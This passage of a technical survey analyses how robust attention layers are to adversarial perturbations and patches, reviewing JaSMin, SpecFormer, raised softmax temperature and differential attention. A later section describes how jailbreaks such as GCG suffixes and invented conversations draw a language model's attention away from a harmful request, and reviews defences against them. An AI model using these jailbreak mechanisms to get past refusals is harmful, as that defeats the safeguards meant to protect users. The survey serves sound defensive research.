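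How far the attacker can move a token therefore matters a lot. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a bounded perturbation of 2 levels out of 256 moves the 768 numbers in one image patch by a distance of at most about 0.2. An adversarial patch can move them by up to 27.7, more than 100 times as far. The query and key maps can then enlarge the difference, and Lovisotto and colleagues found that training makes them do so strongly in the early layers. A bound that holds near the clean image may therefore be useful for analysing the bounded perturbation but is of little use for the patch.

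### What the bounds assume

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their inputs. The global constant considers all pairs of inputs, while a local constant considers only pairs within a small neighbourhood of one input. As that neighbourhood shrinks, the local constant approaches the spectral norm of the Jacobian at that input.

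Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) credits the proof to Kim and colleagues (2021), who showed that if token vectors can have any length up to R, the constant grows at least as fast as R². An attention row split evenly between two tokens shows how this can happen. If the two tokens stay tied while all the token vectors grow, the softmax keeps its maximum sensitivity, a given change in one token changes the logits more, and the values that the weights shift between move further apart.

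Kim and colleagues proposed a repair, L2 attention, which replaces the dot product with a distance and has a global Lipschitz constant for any fixed number of tokens. But it reduced both clean and robust accuracy in the tests that Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran for *SpecFormer*. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, ViT-B's clean accuracy fell from 82.7% to 68.9%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that need no tuning, fell from 48.3% to 39.8%. Hu and colleagues suggest that such strict constraints leave the model too little capacity, and note that L2 attention also forces queries and keys to share the same map.

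A finite constant does exist if the inputs stay within a bounded region, as Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021) proved in *On the Regularity of Attention*. Real transformers meet this condition, because normalisation layers limit the length of every token vector. For tokens of length at most R, Castin and colleagues prove that the constant of one attention head is at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,\|W_V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4N+1)+N}$$

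Here A is the product of the query and key maps divided by √d_k, and W_V is the value map. The bound grows like √N, and some inputs reach this rate, provided N is below a limit that grows exponentially with R². In the two language models checked, BERT and GPT-2, that limit was far above any practical sequence length. Cutting a 224×224 image into 8×8 patches instead of 16×16 would quadruple the number of tokens to 784 and double the worst case.

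Their analysis of very long token vectors connects this rate to the value route. As R grows, each query's weights concentrate on its best-matching token, and the weight route vanishes exponentially fast unless tokens tie for the best match. The remaining sensitivity is at most ‖W_V‖√N. It comes within a constant factor of this bound if one token holds the attention of a fixed fraction of the queries, which is what an attention-capturing attack aims for.

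Attention is less sensitive on ordinary inputs than in the worst case. Castin and colleagues found that the local Lipschitz constant of BERT's attention layers grew roughly like the fourth root of the number of tokens, N, on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland*, and like √N on vectors they had built to be sensitive. They fed these vectors directly into the attention layer, so the experiment does not show that any text could produce them.

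The √N bound treats all attention patterns alike. Yudin and colleagues derive one that depends on the weights:

$$\|J\|\le\|W_V\|\Big(\|P\|+2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i\big\|\mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^{\top}\big\|\Big)$$

where J is the Jacobian of one attention head, X holds the token vectors and pᵢ is the row of query *i*. The term ‖P‖ belongs to the value route and the rest to the weight route. In principle this bound can grow faster with N than the one from Castin and colleagues. In practice it was tighter in the heads and layers of ViT-L on 5,000 ImageNet images.

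The formula also resolves an apparent disagreement. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which the derivative of attention is smallest when the weights are uniform and largest when one element has all the weight, and they link the second case to the attack of Lovisotto and colleagues. Yudin and colleagues say that highly concentrated attention is stabilising. In the formula, ‖P‖ rises to √N when every query puts all its weight on the same token, but the softmax term falls to 0 whenever each query puts all its weight on one token, shared or not. The softmax term usually has much more room to vary because its multiplier, ‖X‖², is so large. If 196 tokens each have length √768, as normalisation without learned rescaling would give them in ViT-B, ‖X‖² is at least 768, whereas ‖P‖ cannot exceed 14. Because the formula takes the maximum over queries, a single query that splits its attention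 between two tokens keeps the softmax term high.

These bounds apply to one head. Luo and colleagues give the rule that the constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants, so the bound for a whole network can grow quickly with depth. Twelve blocks with a constant of 2 each would give a bound of 4,096. A large upper bound does not prove that a model is fragile, since the true constant may be far smaller.

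### JaSMin: penalising the softmax Jacobian

Yudin and colleagues turned their bound into a training penalty called JaSMin. For every head in every layer, it finds the largest value of g₁ = p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) among the queries and adds its logarithm to the loss. The penalty pushes rows to be either flat or sharp. If g₁ is at most 0.1, for example, the largest weight in the row must be below about 11% or above about 89%.

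This version, labelled k = 0, does not limit ‖P‖. A model in which every query puts all its weight on the same token would have the lowest possible penalty but the largest possible value-route amplification. A second version penalises the ratio of g₁ to the same expression computed for the *k*-th largest weight. This pushes each query to spread its weight evenly over at least *k* tokens, so it also discourages queries from all concentrating on one token. The second version does not work directly with left-to-right language models, because the first few tokens have fewer than *k* tokens to attend to.

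They fine-tuned ViT-B without adversarial training and attacked it with bounded perturbations. The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack used 4 steps and AutoAttack used 10. The table shows accuracy, with the limit on the change to each pixel given in brightness levels.

| Data and method | Clean | PGD, 2 levels | PGD, 4 levels | AutoAttack, 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no penalty | 91.1% | 27.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
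| CIFAR-100, SpecFormer | 90.1% | 28.1% | 12.6% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, JaSMin, k = 0 | 88.8% | 32.6% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-100, JaSMin, k = 10 | 91.1% | 30.3% | 15.5% | 2.5% |
| Imagenette, no penalty | 98.0% | 45.0% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| Imagenette, SpecFormer | 98.1% | 45.8% | 16.0% | 7.3% |
| Imagenette, JaSMin, k = 30 | 97.1% | 48.2% | 20.7% | 10.6% |
| Imagenette, JaSMin, k = 70 | 96.4% | 46.0% | 18.6% | 12.0% |

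(CIFAR-100 has small images in 100 classes, and Imagenette is a subset of ten easy ImageNet classes.)

JaSMin is more accurate than the plain model under every attack in this table, but it lowers clean accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The gains under PGD overstate the benefit. With the same pixel limit, the k = 0 model on CIFAR-100 keeps 32.6% accuracy against PGD but only 3.6% against AutoAttack, so AutoAttack fools it on most of the images that four-step PGD does not. Penalising the softmax Jacobian also shrinks the gradients that PGD follows, which may explain part of the gains under PGD. Against single-step attacks on Imagenette, both JaSMin models did slightly worse than the plain one.

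Yudin and colleagues also measured the local Lipschitz constant of the whole CIFAR-100 model after the patch embedding. JaSMin lowered it considerably, while SpecFormer barely changed its average. But every JaSMin model they trained on CIFAR-100 fell below 4% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the drop in local sensitivity was too small to protect most images. They did not test adversarial patches.

### SpecFormer: penalising the weight matrices

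SpecFormer is the earlier of the two methods. Hu and colleagues start from a looser bound, which contains the factor N(N + 1), or 38,612 for 196 tokens, and the norms of the query, key and value maps. They then add the squares of those norms to the training loss, for every head and layer:

$$\lambda\sum_{\text{layers, heads}}\Big(\|W_Q\|^2+\|W_K\|^2+\|W_V\|^2\Big)$$

To save time, they estimate each norm with a single step of power iteration, a method that repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the matrix. Standard training then takes about 1.5 times as long as for a plain transformer, and adversarial training about 2.5 times.

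The penalty acts on both routes. A smaller value map passes on less of any change, and smaller query and key maps make the logits less sensitive to it. Shrinking the query and key maps also flattens attention. If there are no bias terms, halving both maps divides every logit by four, as setting T to 4 would.

Hu and colleagues report average gains across four kinds of vision transformer. Their results for ViT-B vary:

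| Training | Data | Clean accuracy, plain → SpecFormer | AutoAttack accuracy, plain → SpecFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | CIFAR-10 | 93.0% → 96.5% | 9.1% → 10.4% |
| Standard | CIFAR-100 | 78.2% → 85.7% | 5.9% → 6.6% |
| Standard | Imagenette | 98.4% → 99.8% | 11.6% → 20.0% |
| Adversarial | CIFAR-10 | 82.7% → 87.2% | 48.3% → 48.8% |
| Adversarial | CIFAR-100 | 61.2% → 54.9% | 26.1% → 22.8% |
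| Adversarial | Imagenette | 91.4% → 89.8% | 64.4% → 62.0% |

After standard training on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy under a two-step PGD attack from 31.9% to 52.9%, but accuracy under AutoAttack by only 1.3 points. As with JaSMin, most of the gain disappears under the stronger attack. On CIFAR-100, the AutoAttack gain also comes almost entirely from higher clean accuracy, since the attack fools about 92% of correctly classified images with or without the penalty. Only Imagenette shows a clear improvement after standard training.

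With adversarial training, SpecFormer lowered both clean and robust accuracy on two of the three datasets. DeiT-S gained on all three, but by less than one point under AutoAttack. On full ImageNet, an adversarially trained ViT-B gained 1.5 points of clean accuracy and 0.2 points under a 100-step PGD attack.

The rerun by Yudin and colleagues suggests that SpecFormer's effect on clean accuracy depended on the starting model. Their plain ViT-B had 91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 78% in the original tests. Adding SpecFormer reduced clean accuracy by one percentage point in the rerun, whereas it had raised it by seven in the original tests. In both cases the penalty works mainly as a mild regulariser, and neither set of experiments gives a reason to expect protection from an adversarial patch.

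### Entropy and the robustness of explanations

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* contains a result that, unlike the local bounds, covers large changes in attention. If the entropy of the attention weights can't fall below some minimum, the furthest an attack can move them shrinks as that minimum rises. When the minimum is 0, an attack can move a one-hot row all the way to another token. When it equals the entropy of a uniform row, every row has to stay uniform, so the attack can't move the weights at all.

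A model has such a minimum because the lengths of its tokens and the size of its query and key maps limit its logits. The minimum falls roughly exponentially as those maps grow, and it may be too small to protect trained models in practice. In the BERT and GPT-2 models that Castin and colleagues checked, normalisation alone would allow logits in the hundreds, enough to make any row one-hot.

The experiments used ViT-B/16 models trained on Imagenette at different learning rates. Higher rates gave lower attention entropy, and attention further from uniform was easier to alter. This supports the theory, but the attack altered an attribution map built from the attention weights, not a prediction. Its objective rewarded changes in the map and penalised any change in the model's output, so the ideal attack leaves the prediction unchanged.

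Attention weights can change without changing the attention output. The changes in one query's weights always sum to zero, so if weight moves only between tokens with the same value vector, the output stays the same. An attacker could then change the attention map completely without affecting the classification.

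## Raising the softmax temperature

Gu and colleagues proposed Smoothed Attention, a defence that sets the attention temperature T above 1. It adds no parameters and almost no computation.

### The procedure and its results

In ViT-Base, each head normally multiplies the dot products of queries and keys by 1/√64, or 0.125. At T = 1.3 the factor becomes 0.096, and the rest of the attention step stays the same.

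Gu and colleagues do not say which layers they changed, but their equations describe a generic layer, which suggests that every layer gets the same T. They also do not say whether they retrained the model with the new temperature or applied it to a model that was already trained. A retrained model can adapt to the change or even cancel it, whereas an already trained model has learned to work with sharper attention.

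Gu and colleagues tested DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny at temperatures from 1.0 to 1.3 in steps of 0.05, and published the results only as a chart. At T = 1, which leaves the models unchanged, the fooling rates for one adversarial patch are just above 60%, and clean accuracy is 79.9% for DeiT-small and 72.2% for DeiT-tiny. They conclude that raising the temperature makes the models more robust and rarely reduces clean accuracy. They also report, without giving figures, an effective improvement on LeViT and a tiny one on Swin. They attribute the tiny improvement to Swin's architecture. Swin had less to gain because it was already about as robust as the convolutional networks.

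They optimised their patches against the ordinary classification loss and did not try a loss aimed at the attention logits, such as the ones Lovisotto and colleagues designed. The experiment therefore does not show how well smoothing works against attacks that target attention directly.

### A worked example with 197 tokens

Suppose one token's logit is Δ above the logits of the other 196, which are all equal. Its weight is then

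$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+196\,e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

and it needs a gap of Δ = 9.87·T to reach a weight of 99%. The table applies the formula to an adversarial token with a gap of 10 and to a legitimate token with a gap of 3. The last row covers an object that fills 20 tokens, each with a logit 3 above the 177 background tokens.

| | T = 1 | T = 1.3 | T = 2 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of an adversarial token, gap 10 | 99.1% | 91.8% | 43.1% | 5.9% |
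| Gap needed for a weight of 99% | 9.87 | 12.8 | 19.7 | 39.5 |
| Weight of a legitimate token, gap 3 | 9.3% | 4.9% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Combined weight of 20 object tokens, gap 3 | 69.4% | 53.2% | 33.6% | 19.3% |

At T = 1.3, the highest temperature in the published test, the adversarial token still has 92% of the weight. A temperature of 4 reduces this to 6%, but the legitimate token then has only about twice the weight it would have under uniform attention (0.5%). The whole object's share drops from 69% to 19%, and the rest goes to the background. This lowers clean accuracy because the later layers receive a mixture that is mostly background.

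A temperature of 1.3 helps more against a token that holds only part of the attention. With a gap of 5, raising T from 1 to 1.3 cuts the token's weight from 43% to 19%. So if smoothing at T ≤ 1.3 did lower the fooling rate substantially, many of the patches probably had attention weights well below the value near 1 that Gu and colleagues assume in their derivation.

*DRIFT* (2026) also found partial capture, in an adversarial patch attack on π0, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. When the instruction was about a bowl, the region under the patch received 28–33% of the attention from the word "bowl" to the 256 image tokens, compared with 1.7% on the clean image. The region covers about nine of those tokens (3.5%). If those nine had equal logits and all the others were tied, a share of 30% would correspond to a logit gap of about 2.5, and a temperature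 of 1.3 would reduce the share to about 20%. But the measured figure is an average over layers and heads, so the patch could have captured a few heads completely.

Raising the temperature does not lower every attacked token's weight. The weight of token *k* changes with T at the rate

$$\frac{d\alpha_k}{dT}=-\frac{\alpha_k\,(z_k-\bar z)}{T^2}$$

where z̄ is the average logit, weighted by attention. A token with a logit below that average gains weight as T rises. In the 20-token example, one background token has 0.17% of the weight at T = 1 and 0.38% at T = 2. An attacker who works through the value vector and leaves the logit alone therefore gets slightly more influence from smoothing.

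### Does smoothing bring the output closer to the clean one?

The case that Gu and colleagues make for the method rests on an inequality. Let o* be a token's output on the clean image at T = 1, o its output on the attacked image at T = 1, and õ its output on the attacked image at a higher temperature. They state that

$$d(\tilde o,\,o^*)<d(o,\,o^*)$$

where d is the distance between two outputs. They give no proof, and the inequality cannot hold in general. With no attack at all, o equals o* and the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is usually above zero, because smoothing itself moves the output.

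The 20-token object shows how strong an attack must be before the inequality holds. If each object token has a value of 1 and each background token a value of 0, the clean output at T = 1 is 0.69. The attacker changes one background token by setting its value to −1 and raising its logit.

| Logit of the attacked token | Its weight at T = 1 | Distance from clean output, T = 1 | Distance from clean output, T = 2 |
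|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 3.4% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 20.4% | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 97.4% | 1.65 | 0.84 |

Smoothing improves the output under the strongest attack and worsens it in the other rows. The two distances are equal at a logit of about 5.3, where the attacked token has a quarter of the weight at T = 1. This threshold depends on the chosen values, but there is a threshold in any example where smoothing changes the clean output.

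For a model trained at T = 2, the natural baseline is its own clean output at that temperature, which is 0.34 in this example. The attack shifts this output by 0.02 when the logit is 3 and by 0.48 when it is 10, both less than at T = 1. However, the clean output has also halved, and if later layers amplify it to compensate, they amplify the attack too. As a share of the clean output, raising the temperature reduces the effect of the strong attack from 238% to 142% and that of the weak attack from 8% to 6%.

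The derivation also uses the same token vectors for the clean and the attacked image, so it covers the attack's effect on the attention weights but not on the values. It leaves out the skip connection, which adds each token's old vector to the attention output and so makes any change in that output a smaller part of the total.

### An independent test on image segmentation

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, compared their own defence with Smoothed Attention. Their models assign a class to every pixel of a photograph. The attacker places a 150×150-pixel patch in the lower right corner to make the model mislabel the whole scene, either by giving each object the label of a class that is not in the picture or by producing stripes with random labels.

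They score the result by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where two maps both assign a class, divided by the area where either does, averaged over classes. On clean images they compare the model's map with the correct one, so higher is better, but under attack they compare it with the attacker's map, so lower is better. Each cell shows the score without a raised attention temperature, then with one.

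| Segmentation method / backbone | Clean mIoU | Attack: false labels | Attack: stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlocal / ResNet-50 | 42.1 → 41.9 | 40.4 → 32.0 | 28.7 → 23.1 |
| Segmenter / ViT | 49.7 → 44.8 | 70.4 → 57.0 | 60.5 → 48.4 |
| UPerNet / DeiT | 45.4 → 44.1 | 79.2 → 75.1 | 85.1 → 81.8 |
| SeMask / Swin | 49.4 → 45.9 | 30.6 → 22.5 | 26.1 → 19.5 |
| UPerNet / Swin | 47.6 → 47.4 | 22.8 → 18.0 | 17.2 → 14.4 |

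The higher temperature reduced the attacker's success in every row, but did not come close to stopping the attack on the ViT and DeiT models. The clean score fell by 0.1 to 4.8 points, with the largest drop for ViT. UPerNet with Swin became somewhat more robust with almost no loss in clean score.

The architectures rank differently here than in Gu and colleagues' results. DeiT had the smallest relative benefit, with the attacker's score falling by only 4–5%, compared with 16–27% for both Swin models. The larger patch may explain part of the difference. It covers the area of about 88 tokens of 16×16 pixels, so it can draw most of a query's attention without any single token standing out. Raising the temperature does less against many moderately high logits than against one very high logit. The figures are also somewhat noisy or inconsistent. For Segmenter with ViT, Yuan and colleagues give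 undefended scores of 70.4 and 60.5 in this comparison but 74.6 and 64.2 elsewhere in the paper, a gap as large as DeiT's whole improvement.

There appears to be no replication of the original experiment on image classifiers, and no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests a raised attention temperature against adversarial patches. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that adversarial robustness gradually improved as the temperature rose in the softmax that turns the final class scores into probabilities. It did not change the attention temperature, and one of its two models, a ResNet50, has no attention layers.

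### Why retraining can undo the temperature

A model that trains with a higher temperature can cancel it exactly. If training multiplies both the query map and the key map by √T, biases included, every logit returns to its old value:

$$\frac{(\sqrt T\,q_i)\cdot(\sqrt T\,k_j)}{T\sqrt{d_k}}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

A model retrained at a higher temperature can cancel the change by enlarging its query and key weights, each by 14% at T = 1.3 or 41% at T = 2. It can therefore compute everything that the ordinary model can, including attention that adversarial inputs can capture just as easily.

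The temperature may still affect what the model learns. Training starts from flatter attention, and weight decay, which penalises large weights, penalises sharp attention more heavily. Scaling the two maps by √T multiplies their squared size, and so their contribution to an ordinary squared penalty, by T. The model can still learn sharp attention if this lowers the training loss enough to outweigh the added penalty.

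Experiments on small language-style transformers fit this argument. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), researchers trained models to infer a straight-line function from example points in the input and predict its value at a new point. The ordinary model had a mean squared error of 0.000009. Dividing its logits by 2 after training raised the error to 0.0002, and dividing them by 5 raised it to 0.01. A model trained from scratch with a temperature-scaled softmax had an error of 0.000007, slightly lower than the ordinary model's.

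So the finished model depended on its learned attention weights, and retraining removed the error added by the higher temperature. The results don't show whether the query and key maps grew, because they are prediction errors, not weight sizes. A model with linear attention, which has no softmax, also reached an error of 0.000009, so the retrained model may have found a solution that doesn't need sharp attention. Comparing the attention entropy of the retrained and original models on the same inputs could distinguish between these explanations.

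The same experiments also tested whether flatter attention helps on unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers made the function's coefficients up to ten times larger than in training, the error rose to 27.1, compared with 30.0 when a temperature of 2 was applied after training and 30.4 when a temperature was used throughout training. The test involved no attacker, but it shows that flattening attention does not necessarily make a transformer more robust.

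The simplest way to keep training from undoing a higher temperature is to apply it after training and either leave the query and key maps unchanged or freeze them while fine-tuning the rest of the model. A strict limit on the size of the two maps also works. A penalty such as SpecFormer's discourages larger maps that would offset the temperature, but doesn't rule them out.

Normalising the queries and keys removes the problem at its source. If every query and key has length 1, their dot product lies between −1 and 1 however large the maps become. Multiplying it by a fixed scale *s* gives logits between −s and s, so no gap can exceed 2s. With 197 tokens, the largest possible weight is

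$$\alpha_{\max}=\frac{1}{1+196\,e^{-2s}}$$

which is 29% for s = 2.2. Twenty tokens together could still hold 90%, so attention can remain focused on an object, but an adversarial patch that covers 20 tokens could use the same room. The scale has to stay fixed, because a model that learns *s* can raise it and undo the limit. Yuan and colleagues get a similar guarantee in their own defence by squeezing the logits into a fixed range before the softmax.

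These limits constrain the attacker as well as the training process. Raising the temperature alone does not do this, because the normalisation layers still allow very large logits.

### Learned scaling in Robust Vision Transformer

Instead of choosing one temperature for all tokens, a model can learn a separate scale for every pair of positions. Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, did this in RVT, a vision transformer that they assembled from components they had found to be robust. Their method, position-aware attention scaling, multiplies the logits by a learned matrix W_p with one entry for each query and key position:

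$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}\odot W_p}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each logit is multiplied by the matching entry of the matrix. If every entry were 1/T, the formula would reduce to Smoothed Attention. The matrix also encodes each token's position, so it replaces the usual position embedding. After training, it stays the same for every image, so an attacker cannot change it, though one with white-box access can look for positions where the entries are large.

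The matrix acts as the soft mask Mao and colleagues describe, suppressing irrelevant positions, only where logits are positive. A small entry pulls a logit towards 0, so it lowers a logit of 5 but raises one of −5. With an entry of 0.1, a logit of −5 becomes −0.5, and the token's weight relative to a token with a logit of 0 increases 90-fold. Training could also make entries larger than 1, which would sharpen attention.

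The measured benefit of the learned scaling is small. On the smallest RVT, using it instead of ordinary learned position embeddings in the same layers raised robust accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points, depending on the number of layers, and clean accuracy by 0.2 points. The complete RVT-Ti* model shows a larger gain, but most of it comes from also training on images whose patches have been separately cropped, flipped or covered in noise. Its robust accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.7% under a single-step attack and from 11.7% to 18.9% under five-step projected gradient descent.

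Other changes to the architecture mattered more than the scaling. When Mao and colleagues replaced DeiT-tiny's class token with an average over all output tokens, robust accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 22.3% to 28.4%. This supports the suspicion that the read-out explains part of the difference between DeiT and models such as Swin and Mixer, at least for bounded perturbations. They did not test adversarial patches, and attacks of one to five steps are too weak to show that a model is robust.

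Yuan and colleagues later added learned scaling to their five segmentation models and attacked them with the same patches. In the false-label attack, the scaling lowered the attacker's score from 40.4 to 33.4 on Nonlocal and from 22.8 to 15.6 on UPerNet with Swin, and barely changed it on SeMask. It raised the attacker's score from 70.4 to 75.5 on Segmenter with ViT and from 79.2 to 80.3 on UPerNet with DeiT. These last two models use global attention in a transformer backbone, where a patch can affect every other token directly.

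## Sharpening attention instead

Some defences for language models use an attention temperature below 1, which sharpens attention. They target jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. A jailbreak usually surrounds the harmful request with other text. If that text draws attention away from the request, the model may fail to recognise it as harmful. Flattening the attention weights could make this worse.

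### How jailbreaks shift attention

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured this loss of attention. They added up the attention weights from the prompt's last token to the harmful request, then divided the total with the jailbreak text by the total without it to get the attention rate. A rate of 0.3 means that 30% of the original attention remains. They computed the rate for every head and layer of four small open models from 2023 and 2024: Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Mistral 7B.

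Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the first attack examined, adds a suffix after the request and uses gradients to choose its tokens. It ran for 2,000 steps on 100 harmful requests, with a 60-token suffix. In Gemma 2 the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 at the start to about 0.3 at the end, and it also fell in the other three models. Because the suffix length was fixed, this drop came from the choice of tokens, not their number.

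They also examined jailbreaks that reframe the request and jailbreaks that put invented conversations in front of it. These attacks don't move step by step from failure to success, so the researchers took finished jailbreaks and replaced part or all of the added text with the letter "x". The more of the added text they kept, the more often the attack succeeded and the lower the attention rate was.

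This is a correlation, and lost attention may not be what makes the jailbreak work. Attention weights sum to 1, and even harmless meaningful text probably attracts more attention than a row of x's. Adding harmless text of the same length would show how much of the drop is specific to jailbreaks. A more direct test would restore the request's original attention weights during a successful jailbreak and check whether the model refuses again.

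Hu, Chen and Ho also tested two existing defences, Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM. Stronger settings of both raised the attention rate and lowered the attack's success rate. But both defences alter the prompt, so they may work by damaging the jailbreak text, with the higher attention rate as a side effect.

### Attention Sharpening

Attention Sharpening applies a temperature below 1 to the part of each attention row that covers the prompt. When the model generates a new token, its query attends to the *n* prompt tokens and to the text generated so far. If α is the ordinary weight and z the logit, the new weight on prompt token *i* is

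$$\alpha'_i=\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j\Big)\,\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

The first factor keeps the prompt's total share of attention unchanged, and the second redistributes that share within the prompt. The method needs no retraining and adds no model passes.

To test it, Hu, Chen and Ho collected four kinds of jailbreak prompts that had all succeeded on the undefended models, so the success rate without a defence is 100% by construction. They measured answer quality on 805 ordinary instructions by win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. They chose a temperature for each model and describe the range from 0.2 to 0.4 as generally favourable.

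| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Win rate, undefended → sharpened |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 79.5% → 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 79.1% → 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86.8% → 84.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 87.1% → 84.4% |
| Average | 51% | 83.2% → 80.7% |

Token Highlighter did about as well, with 48% attack success and a win rate of 82.9%, but it must compute a gradient for each prompt. SmoothLLM lowered attack success to 29% but also lowered the win rate to 66.1%.

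The way the prompts were selected exaggerates the benefit. The models sample their answers at random, so some of these jailbreaks would probably fail if someone ran them again without a defence. Almost any change to the model would also break some prompts tuned to the original.

The adaptive test avoids this problem because Hu, Chen and Ho ran GCG directly against the sharpened models. Its average success rate was 42% at T = 1, 34% at T = 0.4 and 23% at T = 0.2. The size of the drop varied widely between models. Lowering T from 1 to 0.2 cut the rate from 63% to 11% on Qwen2.5, but only from 11% to 9% on Llama 3.1.

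GCG was the only attack they adapted. It relies on gradients, and sharpening can cause gradient masking, so GCG may have failed to find jailbreaks that still exist. Some of the other attacks in the study rewrite prompts and check the model's answers, without using gradients. Running those against the sharpened models would be a fairer test.

It is also unclear why sharpening works when it does. Hu, Chen and Ho expect that it may either return attention to the harmful request and trigger a refusal, or concentrate attention on the jailbreak text, so that the model loses track of the request and gives no useful harmful answer. Their results for the defence are success rates and win rates, which do not distinguish between these effects. The second effect would be a weak basis for a defence, because the model would be attending to text the attacker wrote.

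A single temperature for every head may also be too crude. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights within each head unchanged, but selects about 20% of the heads and learns to scale their outputs. It multiplies each selected head's output by a positive number computed from that head's query, so it can amplify some heads and weaken others. The rest of the model stays frozen.

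With 120 training examples, the method raised the share of harmful prompts that OpenChat-3.5 rejected from 43% to 97% across nine kinds of attack, six of which were absent from training. The model also refused more of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, up from 4.0% to 7.6%. The rejection rate was highest when the method rescaled 20–30% of the attention heads and fell when it rescaled more.

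### Differential attention

Differential attention changes the softmax in another way that its designers meant to sharpen focus. Each head computes two attention maps from separate queries and keys, and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first:

$$\text{output}=(A_1-\lambda A_2)\,V$$

The number λ is usually learned, starting from 0.8. If both maps give some weight to the same irrelevant tokens, the subtraction removes most of that weight. One might expect the subtraction to remove an attacker's influence too.

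Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that it can do the opposite. Let ρ be the size of the second map's gradient with respect to the input, relative to the first map's, and let θ be the angle between the two gradients. The gradient of the combined map then has the size

$$\|\nabla A_{\text{diff}}\|=\|\nabla A_1\|\sqrt{1+\lambda^2\rho^2-2\lambda\rho\cos\theta}$$

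Suppose λ = 0.8 and the two maps have gradients of equal size. The combined map is then 0.2 times as sensitive as the first map alone if both maps respond to a change in the same way, and 1.8 times as sensitive if they respond in opposite ways. The subtraction cancels most of a disturbance that affects both maps equally, but an attacker can look for one that affects them differently.

Takahashi and colleagues also argue that training favours opposed gradients, since the method works best when the first map gives high weight to informative tokens and the second gives them low weight. They don't prove this, but they did often measure opposed gradients in trained models. The extra sensitivity doesn't require opposed gradients. If the first map is as sensitive as ordinary attention, the formula implies that the combined map is more sensitive whenever cos θ is below 0.4, which includes gradients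 that partly agree.

Differential attention also allows a wider range of token weights, from −λ to 1 instead of the 0 to 1 of ordinary attention. At λ = 0.8, an attacker could in principle change a token's weight by as much as 1.8. A negative weight pushes the output away from the attacked value, so the earlier description of the output moving from the clean average towards that value no longer holds.

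In experiments by Takahashi and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, one-layer vision transformers with differential attention were easier to attack than ordinary ones, with either bounded perturbations or adversarial patches. On CIFAR-10, they also varied the starting value of λ and attacked the models with changes of at most one brightness level. They counted every changed prediction as a successful attack.

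| Starting value of λ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 40.7% | 67.7% | 85.0% | 75.3% | 49.6% | 41.6% |

The rise up to 0.8 fits the theory, but the fall beyond 0.8 does not, because the formula predicts that sensitivity keeps growing with λ when the opposed gradients have fixed size. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that too much subtraction reduces the vulnerability. The starting value of λ may also be a poor guide to its value in each model after training.

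On CIFAR, adding layers made models with differential attention harder to attack when pixels changed by one brightness level, and they eventually did better than the ordinary transformer. With changes of four levels, attacks succeeded on most images for both designs. Takahashi and colleagues attribute the improvement with depth to noise cancellation that builds up from layer to layer, and they derive a depth at which the two designs should cross over. But their formula compares two constants raised to the same power, so whichever is smaller at one layer is smaller at every depth. A crossover would require the average sensitivity or cancellation per layer to change with depth.

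The advantage of depth was also absent from four-layer models trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Differential attention was more vulnerable to changes of one level (28.2% attack success, compared with 23.1% for ordinary attention) and to patches of 8×8 pixels (64.7% compared with 61.4%). It did slightly better only against changes of four levels. These differences are much smaller than the effect of λ in the one-layer models, so the case against differential attention in deeper networks is weaker than the CIFAR-10 table suggests.

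### What counts as sharper

*Integral Transformer* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) compared the attention entropy of several designs in language models with 125 million parameters. On 1,600 text samples, ordinary attention had the lowest entropy, so its weights were the most concentrated. Differential attention is meant to sharpen attention, but its entropy was among the highest in every layer, so by this measure it spreads attention out.

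This is probably because ordinary language models put much of their attention weight on a few tokens with little meaning, such as punctuation and the marker at the start of a text. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, differential attention moved much of that weight to words that carry content. It can therefore focus better on relevant text and still have a flatter distribution overall.

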